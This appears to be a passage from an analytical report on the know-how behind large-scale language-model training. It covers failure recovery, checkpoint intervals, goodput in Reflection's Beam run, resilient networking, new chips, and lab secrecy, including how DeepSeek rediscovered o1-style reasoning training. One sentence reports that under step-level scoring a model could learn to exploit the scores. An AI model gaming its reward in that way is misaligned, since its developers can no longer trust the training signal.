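If each save had paused Llama 3's training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would have been about 14 minutes, and saving and repeating lost work would have taken about 7 percent of the time. Ten-minute restarts would have taken another 5 percent. The total, nearly 13 percent, is more than Meta lost, so Meta must have been faster at saving, restarting or both.

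This table shows the formula's results for Llama 3's cluster and for one four times as large with equally reliable parts. The largest values are rough because the formula leaves out failures during a restart.

| Pause per save | Time to restart | Time lost, 16,384 chips | Time lost, 65,536 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 13% | 36% |
| 1 second | 10 minutes | 7% | 24% |
| 1 second | 2 minutes | 2% | 7% |

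Shortening the pause helps, but on the larger cluster most of the remaining lost time comes from restarts. The share lost to restarts, R/M, grows in proportion to the number of chips, while the share lost to saving and repeated work grows only with the square root of that number.

Solar Open's developers trained on 60 servers and had a failure about every 56 hours. Saving a checkpoint took an estimated 18 seconds during the main part of pretraining. Saving every 45 minutes would have wasted the least time, but they saved every 134 minutes. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, checkpoints and repeated work took up 2.2 percent of the time, when 1.3 percent was possible. On Llama 3's cluster, an interval three times too long would have raised the loss from 7 percent to 12 percent. The same gap in knowledge therefore wastes more training time on a bigger cluster, even when the missing knowledge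 is a formula that anyone can look up.

### Finding the faulty machine

The most detailed public account of how to reduce these losses is *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025), from the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It describes a system called ByteRobust. With this system, a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of elapsed time on productive training.

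ByteDance relies first on health checks. A small program on every machine looks for known signs of trouble every few seconds without using the GPUs. It detects a missing GPU within 10 seconds, a crashed operating system within 2 seconds and a failed network card within 30 seconds. Without these checks, ByteDance would have had to wait about ten minutes for PyTorch to reach the time limit that Aljbab and Barrak identified.

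In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a machine flagged by these checks resolved a third of the failures. The system resolved another 23 percent by trying again and 9 percent by undoing a recent code change. Engineers improve the software throughout a months-long run, so ByteDance treats their mistakes as a normal cause of failure. It also delays non-urgent changes until the next hardware fault, when the job has to stop anyway.

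To find a slow machine, Meta measures how long each GPU spends exchanging data. The slow GPU spends the least time because it arrives last at each exchange and the others have to wait for it, so an engineer who looked for the slowest communication would pick a healthy GPU. Meta's software also traces complete hangs by working out which machine the others are waiting for. When the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

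ByteDance accepts less precision in locating faults. When a job hangs, ByteRobust records what each process is doing and flags the processes that differ from the majority as suspect. It then removes the whole group of machines those processes belong to, often eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Removing a few healthy machines wastes much less GPU time than keeping thousands of GPUs idle while an engineer looks for the exact cause.

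Silent corruption needs a different method because nothing looks unusual. ByteDance repeats part of the training on small groups of machines, divided in two different ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first test puts them in six groups of consecutive numbers, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 gives a wrong result. The second test groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups. This works if only one machine is faulty and the fault recurs during the tests. Wan and colleagues found that usually only one machine was faulty.

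Only about 1 percent of failures needed this procedure, but a team can't rely on standard tools to do the same job. Nvidia's diagnostic program caught 70 percent of silent corruption cases at ByteDance. At Meta, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion once suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Its engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those weights.

### Restarting with less lost work

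After the system removes a machine, getting a replacement from the cluster's scheduler can take minutes, so large operators keep spares running with the software already installed. ByteDance estimates the probability that a machine fails in a day and assumes that failures are independent, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. It then keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases, which is only four for 1,024 machines. With these spares, jobs recovered up to 10.9 times as fast as when the whole job went back into the queue.

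Smaller projects need proportionally more spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers, with another four in reserve and hardware problems almost every week. Machine failures are also only approximately independent, because one failed network switch can disconnect 32 of ByteDance's machines at once.

Asynchronous checkpoints shorten the pause in training. The forward and backward calculations read the weights but don't change them, so the software can copy the weights to ordinary memory while those calculations run. The optimizer must wait until the copy is complete because it overwrites the originals. A separate process can then write the copy to disk while training continues. ByteDance also sends a second copy to a machine in a different group, since it sometimes removes a whole group of machines.

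Wan and colleagues tested this on more than 16,000 GPUs, saving a checkpoint after every step so that a failure would lose almost no work. The standard method in Megatron-LM paused training for 13 seconds at each save and cut training speed to 43 percent of normal. ByteRobust paused it for 0.02 seconds, and training ran at 99 percent of normal speed.

Another team can't assume it would get the same result. In Aljbab and Barrak's tests, keeping copies in another machine's memory slowed training by 4 to 176 percent, depending on the model and how they split it. With a larger model in one arrangement, training froze before they introduced any fault. Saving a small model to disk slowed training by only 0.5 percent, and they calculated that disk was the better choice for that model unless failures came every few seconds. These percentages come from eight GPUs and don't carry over to large clusters,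 but they are a good reason to test a published method on one's own model before relying on it.

With local recovery, most of the cluster keeps running when a GPU fails. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into several replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. Only the replica with the failed GPU restarts. The others continue on their share of the text, and the recovering replica fetches the current weights from them. In tests on nearly 100,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three. The amount of text per step varies as a result, which could affect learning, but experiments on 256 GPUs showed no significant harm to the final model.

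### Tests before the run and people during it

Operators can find some bad machines by checking them before a run begins, which matters most for new equipment. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service, so the developers expected more faulty GPUs. Someone had to submit a new job by hand after every error.

Tests on a few machines miss problems that depend on scale. Solar Open's training run took eight hours to start, a delay that had not appeared in trials on two to four servers. Data requests reached the storage system as many small, scattered reads instead of the long, continuous ones the developers expected. With sixty servers reading at once, these requests overloaded the part of the storage system that tracks where files are. Staff from the companies responsible for the model, the cluster software, the chips and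 the storage had to compare their measurements to find the cause. After they reorganized the files and adjusted the storage, the run started in less than eight minutes.

Even a long list of tests can miss many of the ways faults spread. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 72,550 repair tickets from one AI platform at a very large operator. In 49 percent of them, a fault had spread between layers, for example from hardware to the software that manages it. The planned tests covered only 20 to 25 percent of the possible paths in the researchers' model. Faults that crossed all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those that stayed in one layer. The coverage figure is less certain than the repair times because the researchers drew up the list of paths themselves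 and were proposing a better test plan.

Someone also has to be available when automatic recovery fails. On the Solar Open cluster, the four successful automatic recoveries had a median downtime of 1.9 hours. The 17 manual ones had a median of 3.3 hours, and the longest took 53 hours, partly because some failures happened at night or on weekends. Automatic restarts can also fail repeatedly, as when one job failed 30 times in a row because each restart ran into the same problem.

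### Reflection's Beam run

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. The American company Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens using 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the engineers kept the run going.

Their training framework, Unicron, began as a version of Megatron-LM, and they used public software for attention and for communication between experts. But they built their own scheduler, checkpoint service, measurement system and service for detecting and repairing faulty machines.

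Connections between chips are much faster within a rack than between racks, so Reflection kept the most demanding communication inside each rack. It used 16 of the 18 servers in a rack for the main job. The other two ran less important work and served as spares. Repaired servers had to pass a test lasting two to two and a half hours before rejoining. A full checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, and the system saved one every 250 steps without noticeably slowing training.

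Before launch, one person took charge of collecting and checking all changes to the software. The team then froze the code and tested the final version at a smaller scale, comparing loss, speed and memory use with expected values. During the run, two people were always on call, with 24-hour shifts and a meeting at each handover. They recorded every failure and its fix in a shared logbook that later shifts could search.

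The run took 21.9 days, but Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them. In the remaining 20.2 days, the job recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every 4.7 hours. That works out to one interruption per chip about every 3.3 years, compared with nearly six years for Llama 3, though the two counts may not include exactly the same events.

Several power problems took down the whole cluster, but other failures were mundane. In one case, the job crashed because its login credentials for other services had expired. The team already had a fix, but it had missed the code freeze, so the engineers had to add it during the run.

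When network cards failed, a bug in version 2.27 of NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, made the job hang without an error until PyTorch's time limit ended it. Reflection used a workaround until Nvidia fixed the bug in version 2.28.

The median recovery took 9.7 minutes. The system needed 5.5 minutes to detect the failure, shut down the job and find machines for it, and another 4.2 to start training again. Reflection's earlier runs had led it to expect frequent interruptions, and it had already studied where the restart time went. Among other measures, it had a few machines read each checkpoint and pass it on, so that thousands of machines didn't read the same files at once.

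Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps that the developers keep. Beam's overall goodput was 77.0 percent, so about five days were not spent on such steps. The 1.7 days of other use account for part of that time. If all 103 recoveries had taken the median time, they would account for only another 17 hours. The remaining 63 hours or so must have gone mainly to repeated work and to recoveries much longer than the median.

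Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the training steps with all the fixes it had collected. It had adjusted alert thresholds, changed how often it saved checkpoints and improved its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2 percent to 92.3 percent. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the fixes, because the reported figures are consistent only if the lower one includes the 1.7 days of other use. Without those days, goodput before the relaunch was about 81 percent. The later period also lasted just 3.4 days, so luck may have contributed.

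Goodput doesn't measure how fast the chips work while they are training. That requires model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation. A standard approximation is

MFU = 6Ar/(NP),

where A is the number of weights used per token, r the number of tokens processed per second, N the number of chips and P the peak speed of one chip. The factor of six covers the multiplications and additions in the forward and backward calculations.

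Beam reached an MFU of 21 percent when running steadily, but averaged only 18 percent because training was slow after every restart. It typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of full speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it got there. Reflection calls this the "MFU climb" and doesn't explain what causes it. The run lost about a seventh of its potential output to these slow periods, much more than it would have lost to 103 recoveries of median length. Goodput includes the slow periods as productive time.

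After all losses, Beam's training used about 13 percent of the arithmetic that its chips could have performed at peak speed in 21.9 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an MFU of 55.2 percent for an earlier ByteDance run on 12,288 GPUs. That figure excludes interruptions, so it is more fairly compared with Beam's 21 percent. The difference is weak evidence that one team had more know-how than the other, because ByteDance was training a 175-billion-weight model on different chips, and the extra communication between Beam's experts makes a high MFU harder to reach.

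After pretraining, Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Roughly 80 percent of the machines ran the model on practice tasks while the rest updated its weights. If a machine running tasks failed, the system could usually replace it without stopping the updates. The system resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures automatically, and only 16 percent of all failures affected the part updating the weights.

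### What Reflection could have read beforehand

Most of the general methods were already public. In 2024, the Llama 3 paper described automatic recovery and tools for finding slow chips. By October 2025, ByteDance had described its use of health checks, spare machines and asynchronous checkpoints. Even the idea of writing down every failure for the next shift could be found in the OPT-175B logbook.

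The three changes that Reflection lists as raising goodput are harder to classify. The formula for checkpoint intervals is old, but it requires M and d, which a team can measure only on its own cluster. Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance decides when to raise an alarm. For instance, it waits for repeated network warnings before removing a machine, because many network faults correct themselves. The right number of warnings depends on how often the local network recovers, so a team that copies a threshold from another cluster may remove healthy machines. Better hardware detection likewise depends on seeing which signals come before failures on a team's own machines. *From Detection to Recovery* looked for such signals in ten GPU failures and found that no single one was reliable, even when the same server failed twice in a similar way.

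Other problems only became visible in the full system. Reflection's software gathered measurements from all the machines one at a time, which took about 15 seconds per step on roughly 6,000 GPUs. The engineers cut this to about one second by combining the measurements into a few large transfers. They also found that one small operation, which rescales the signals inside the model, was using so much of each chip that communication had to wait. Replacing it with another Nvidia version made every step 10 percent faster. Neither fix required deep insight once someone had measured the problem, and other teams can now read about both.

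Reflection's losses give a rough idea of what this kind of knowledge is worth. If goodput had been 92.3 percent from the beginning, excluding days when the chips were put to other use, the run would have ended about two days earlier, saving around 300,000 chip-hours, or a tenth of the run. The know-how barrier here is probably smaller than that for a team with Reflection's tools, because a veteran team would also have had to learn how a new cluster behaves. Reflection found that the number of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its training software.

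This estimate leaves out the work of building the tools. ByteRobust's controller, monitoring program, analyzer and checkpoint software total about 40,000 lines of code, and Wan and colleagues had been using the system for more than a year when they published. A new team that has read their paper knows what to build, but still has to write or find equivalent software and make it work with a different scheduler, network and storage system. Until that software works, its engineers will restart jobs by hand, as Salamandra's developers did, on a cluster that may fail several times a day.

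## Whether larger clusters and new hardware raise the barrier

Reflection pretrained Beam on about 6,000 chips, and the largest pretraining jobs use more than ten times as many. Such growth arguably keeps the know-how barrier high, because each tenfold increase in scale brings failures that nobody has seen before, and only the few companies with such clusters encounter them. If so, by the time others learned the fixes, those companies would have moved to larger clusters that required new fixes.

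### What changes at 100,000 chips

If chips failed as often as they did during Llama 3's training, a job on 100,000 of them would stop about every 31 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, restarts would take up a third of the time. Pausing 30 seconds to save each checkpoint and repeating the work lost since the last one would raise the total loss to about half, even at the best checkpoint interval.

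Meta's own figures are worse, with Salpekar and colleagues reporting a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job took up to ten minutes, which left 44 percent of the time for training, before counting any repeated work. On 32,000 GPUs, the same approach had taken up only 3 to 5 percent of the time.

The number of GPUs doesn't fully explain why the larger cluster failed more often. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger cluster may have been less reliable when it was new, or its network, which connected several buildings, may have caused additional failures.

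Restarts also took longer. Setting up connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's modified version of Nvidia's software. When Meta deliberately caused a failure, all 98,000 GPUs stalled together, which triggered a safeguard against sudden changes in power use and added 45 seconds to the pause.

Slow machines also become a bigger problem as clusters grow. Suppose each GPU has a one in 100,000 chance of being late at each step. With 1,000 GPUs, at least one late GPU would delay about 1 percent of steps, but with 100,000 GPUs the figure would be 63 percent. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) found that such delays are typically invisible in small clusters and dominate beyond a few dozen servers. A newcomer would therefore meet this problem long before reaching frontier scale.

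Most of the trouble at 100,000 chips comes from familiar failures that happen more often, but some of it is new. Restarting everything after each failure no longer works for either kind.

### Carrying on without the failed part

Meta's replacement is the local recovery described earlier, which restarts only the group of GPUs that failed. Getting that group back into the training run is difficult because the healthy groups keep updating their weights while it recovers.

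Suppose the healthy groups are about to start step 100. While they compute their corrections for that step, the returning group copies their weights as they stood after step 99. The returning group then contributes a correction of zero. All the groups apply the same pooled correction, so they start step 101 with identical weights.

Nvidia's standard communication software made this hard because it needs a full list of participants at the start. Meta wrote a replacement in which CPUs control which groups take part and GPUs move the data. Meta also had to choose the size of the groups. With smaller groups, each failure removes less capacity, but every group needs enough memory for the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 groups.

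Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would train at full speed for eight, stop for three, and run with 11 of its 12 groups for the other seven. The three-minute figure appears to assume two fixes that Meta had not yet retested at full scale. The pauses measured in the test add up to nearly five minutes, which would put the result closer to 72 percent. Meta could run only one short test at this size, so even its engineers had little practice with the method.

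*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from Google DeepMind, further reduces the need for chips to work in sync. Separate groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model for many steps without waiting for one another. A central program regularly merges parts of the weights from whichever learners have reported, provided enough have, and gives more influence to those that have processed more text. The copies diverge between merges, but in the team's experiments the finished models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

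The table shows the share of the cluster's capacity that would go into useful training, according to the team's model.

| Response to a failure | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every chip | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| Drop the faulty part and continue in lockstep | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Train with eight separate learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |

In the model, each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in Llama 3's training, but reconfiguring the job takes only tens of seconds. The team used about a thousand real chips to simulate the failures of roughly a million. This is a reasonable test of whether learning can continue despite constant interruptions, but it can't reveal problems like Meta's power safeguard.

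### Networks that route around faults

Many failures in a large cluster occur in the network. A conventional connection sends each transfer along a single path, so a broken link can delay or crash the whole job. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al.) describes Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), an alternative that OpenAI and Microsoft developed with several chipmakers. MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths. Each packet includes the memory address where its data belongs, so packets can arrive in any order. If a packet is lost, MRC stops using that path and later sends test packets to check whether the path has recovered.

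The physical network changed as well. An 800-gigabit connection can be split into eight 100-gigabit connections to separate networks, so losing one removes an eighth of the capacity. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that previously a training job would have failed if the link between a GPU's network card and its nearest switch broke.

During a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four switches in the network's second tier without having to coordinate with the people running the job. In another job, on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical component repeatedly cut four links. Throughput fell by about a quarter for a minute and then recovered. A fault in the optical component on the network card can still crash a job, but Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

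Engineers designed MRC partly so that very small teams could run several supercomputers. Broken links between switches have so little effect that repairing them is now a low priority. The cluster's growth led them to build a system that needs less skilled attention than the one it replaced.

Some links run slowly for an hour or more without failing, and standard communication software keeps using them as if they were healthy. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a library that measures the speed of each route between GPUs during normal training. When a route stays slow, the library works out a new schedule for which GPU sends what to which, and switches to it in about 12 milliseconds without stopping the job. In simulations, training with a degraded link was up to 4.99 times as fast as with a fixed schedule.

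The real prototype had only eight GPUs in two servers, so it is unknown whether MCCL would work on a large cluster. But its developers, who are academic and independent researchers, could study a problem that arises in very large clusters without having such a cluster.

### How quickly others can learn this

The companies with the largest clusters encounter such problems first, but they have published a surprising amount about them. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication library that Meta developed for Llama 4, and Meta has released the code. The library cut job startup time by a factor of up to 11 on 96,000 GPUs. OpenAI and its partners released the MRC specification under an open license in May 2026.

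Salpekar and colleagues point out that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions continuing training with fewer chips after a local failure but gives no details. But by the spring of 2026, both Meta and Google DeepMind had published detailed methods for doing this.

A team can also find some of the problems before it has the cluster. Meta built a program that simulates a huge training job on CPUs, skipping the GPU calculations but running much of the surrounding software. Engineers used it to find that deciding which groups of GPUs were healthy would take nine seconds with 100,000 GPUs. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds and later measured the same delay on the real cluster. The program can't find faults in the GPUs or their code, but it lets engineers practice on part of the system at much lower cost.

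Whether this is fast enough depends on how quickly clusters grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a tenfold increase takes almost two years. The number of chips grows more slowly because newer chips are faster. Meta published its large-cluster methods within about a year of releasing Llama 4. On this limited evidence, written accounts can reach outsiders before the leaders' clusters grow another tenfold, though outsiders still have to make the methods work.

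Some of the know-how now comes with the equipment. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have built MRC into network cards, so a buyer doesn't have to design a method for avoiding broken links. The buyer still needs suitable switches and a network laid out to use MRC.

A developer can also rent a cluster instead of building one. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 for Nvidia GB300 chips and other hardware in Colossus 2, a data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A developer that rents doesn't have to learn how to build or power a data center. But Reflection wrote its own scheduler, checkpoint service and repair system for Beam, so a company that rents chips may still need much of the know-how for running a job on them. Reflection could also lose access to the cluster, because after the first three months either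 side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A thief that no provider would accept as a customer couldn't rent a cluster.

### Starting again on new chips

Moving to an unfamiliar type of chip can bring back problems that engineers had already solved. *SIGMA* (2025) describes how a Microsoft Research team trained a model with 200 billion weights on 2,048 unnamed accelerators that were early in their commercial life. At first, a typical job on more than 1,440 of them lasted 2.67 hours before failing. Llama 3's training ran for about as long between failures on more than ten times as many chips.

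Many failures had no clear error code, and the team also found mistakes in basic calculations, including a case where matrix multiplications that should have matched gave different results. Another bug, in the software for the model's attention layers, took four days to diagnose. The longest diagnosis took 14 days and found a poor choice of initial weights, to which the team lost 15 days of training. The chips didn't cause that problem, but on new hardware the engineers had to consider both the chips and their own training choices each time something went wrong.

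The team quickly made training more reliable by testing servers before assigning them to jobs, collecting new measurements as unfamiliar faults appeared and turning each diagnosis into an automatic check. Average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to less than ten minutes. About four months after the system's launch, a job on 2,048 chips ran for more than 79 hours without interruption. The main training run lasted 75 days with only one episode of instability, and its MFU of 21 percent matched Beam's when Beam was running steadily. Microsoft released the software, so the next team to use such chips has less to discover.

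DeepSeek has had much more difficulty with Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on them after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for running the model.

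There has been some progress since then. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training is a much easier test than pretraining, at least in the amount of computing. It took less than 0.2 percent of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

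DeepSeek then published Ascend versions of DeepGEMM, DeepEP and other software at the end of September. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek's next main model would be trained on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the chip and 2027 as the likely date. DeepSeek's most recent release, on December 2, was code for running a finished model on Ascend, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A full DeepSeek pretraining run on Ascend therefore remains a plan.

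These cases don't show that new hardware raises the know-how barrier, defined earlier as the gap between newcomers and veterans using the same chips. DeepSeek's engineers were experienced and had the manufacturer's help, so a veteran team would probably have struggled too. A new chip can even narrow the gap because veterans lose some of their advantage, although Microsoft's methods for finding faults clearly carried over. The practical problem is greatest for a team that has to use unfamiliar chips while its rivals keep the ones they know. Export controls can put a developer in that position, but then much of its disadvantage comes from the chips themselves.

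### Whether staying close requires the largest clusters

The strongest reason to doubt that larger clusters raise the barrier is that developers have trained good models on 2,000 to 10,000 accelerators. DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048 and Beam used 6,144. On clusters of that size, the published methods for restarting a job work well enough, and a team may never need to learn what happens at 100,000.

The largest sites are now far beyond this. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had computing power equivalent to 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, came second in computing power, with the equivalent of about a million H100s. Such estimates are rough and change quickly. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind a site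 that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

A site of this size isn't necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI cautions that the buildings may not be networked together and that several customers or jobs may share the site. Salpekar and colleagues cite models trained on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, but the largest production job that engineers have described in any detail seems to be OpenAI's, which used 75,000. Reinforcement learning can also use many chips without keeping them all synchronized, as it did for Beam.

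A team with a smaller cluster can often make up for it by training longer. At Beam's overall speed, a model that needed ten times as much computing as Beam would take about four and a half months on 10,000 of the same chips, or 18 days on 75,000 if efficiency didn't drop. The run on the smaller cluster would be interrupted only about every three hours, about as often as Meta's Llama 3 run.

This stops working if frontier models come to need far more computing. Training a model that needed a hundred times as much computing as Beam would take 10,000 chips nearly four years. To finish in a useful time, a follower would need a much larger cluster and the know-how to run it, unless better methods reduced the computing required. Leading developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, so outsiders can't tell how close frontier models are to that scale.

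## Secrecy and the movement of people

Leading developers used to publish their computing budgets and many other details that they now keep secret. How much this secrecy raises the know-how barrier depends on how long outsiders take to work out the missing details and how often the people who know them change employers.

### What closed laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of layers, their width, the batch size, the learning rate and the share of training text from each source. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Readers learned that such predictions can work at that scale, but not how to set up the small runs. Google's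 2022 report on PaLM described the architecture, the data and even the loss spikes, but its report on PaLM 2, published two months after the GPT-4 report, left out the model's size and architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to about 250,000 characters, but its section on data and training has only three short paragraphs. One explains how to compare scores with those of earlier models. In the other two, about 110 words in all, OpenAI says it trained the model on diverse, filtered data and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. A system card is a safety document and isn't expected to contain a full recipe, but these two paragraphs are too general to help an engineer reproduce any of the training.

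Google DeepMind also restricts its research papers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that the company delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer today, the 2017 Google design behind nearly all large language models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind has blocked other papers entirely. The six-month delay suggests that managers expect the methods they are willing to publish to lose much of their commercial value in that time.

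The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Part of the drop reflects changes to the index, which in 2025 introduced new criteria and covered several companies for the first time. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found companies most secretive about training data and computing. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

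These scores are only a rough guide to how much know-how gets out. The index also gives points for disclosures about how people use a model, which don't help anyone train one, and IBM's models are not at the frontier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as high on disclosure of training inputs as the other nine, which include OpenAI and Google, companies that also sell to consumers. The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed.

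### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of outsiders rediscovering a secret began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that scores kept rising with more of this training and more time to reason, but not which tasks, rewards or algorithm it had used. It also hid the model's reasoning from users, apart from a few published examples, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

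DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days later, with its weights and an account of the method. It already had a strong base model in DeepSeek-V3 and a suitable algorithm, which it had published in February 2024. In this algorithm, the model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward. The software then compares each reward with the others in the group:

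Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and sd is the standard deviation. If four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The optimizer makes answers with positive values more likely. Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good each answer was likely to be.

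DeepSeek still had to find out what to reward. OpenAI had published work in 2023 that favored scoring every step of a solution, and another plausible approach was to search through many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek tried and abandoned both. With step scoring, steps were hard to define and judge, and the model could learn to exploit the scores. The search had far too many possible continuations to explore.

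DeepSeek succeeded with a much simpler method. It trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct final answers and the right format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on several thousand readable examples, then added further rounds of training. It later put the computing cost at $294,000, excluding the base model. The experiments leading up to R1 would have cost more, but each attempt was cheap compared with pretraining.

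As with retraining GPT-4, just knowing that the goal is reachable helps. Suppose a team thinks an approach has a 10 percent chance of being workable, and that if it is, each experiment has a 20 percent chance of success. After ten failures, the team should put the chance that the approach works at about 1 percent and the chance that the next experiment succeeds at about one in 400, so a sensible manager would stop. If a rival has shown that the approach works, the next experiment still has a 20 percent chance of success after the same ten failures.

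Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 in the same week, with a similarly simple method that also did without step-by-step scoring and elaborate search. That makes a lucky guess or a single leak a less likely explanation. Distillation may still have helped DeepSeek. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, though its web data might have contained some. Either way, OpenAI's hidden reasoning would have been hard to copy in bulk.

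The 130 days also understate how long OpenAI had the method to itself. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a secret reasoning project at the company. If that project led to o1, OpenAI's lead lasted at least 14 months, and outsiders caught up quickly only after the announcement.

A company can therefore protect a method better by hiding the model as well. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that models typically spend months in internal use before release. They argue that companies will have more reason to keep a model internal when it can speed up their own research. But companies also like to announce their successes. In 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rivals therefore knew that a model could reach that standard months before they could use the model itself.

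### A secret that has lasted longer

OpenAI still hasn't published the composition of GPT-4's training data, 45 months after the model's release. If unconfirmed reports from the summer of 2023 were right that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, its architecture stayed secret for a much shorter time. Open-weight developers also keep their training data secret. 吕 (2026) argues in the Chinese business press article *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* that this preserves their main technical advantage.

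Data mixtures are probably harder to rediscover than R1's reward rule because they come from thousands of small decisions about sources, filters and proportions. The reward rule fits in a sentence, and a team could tell from the rising scores that it worked. Outsiders can infer from a rival's good model that a good mixture exists, but not which decisions mattered. They may also find a different mixture that works just as well, as fully open projects have done at smaller scale. The exact mixture can therefore stay secret for years after its advantage has gone, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened with GPT-4's data.

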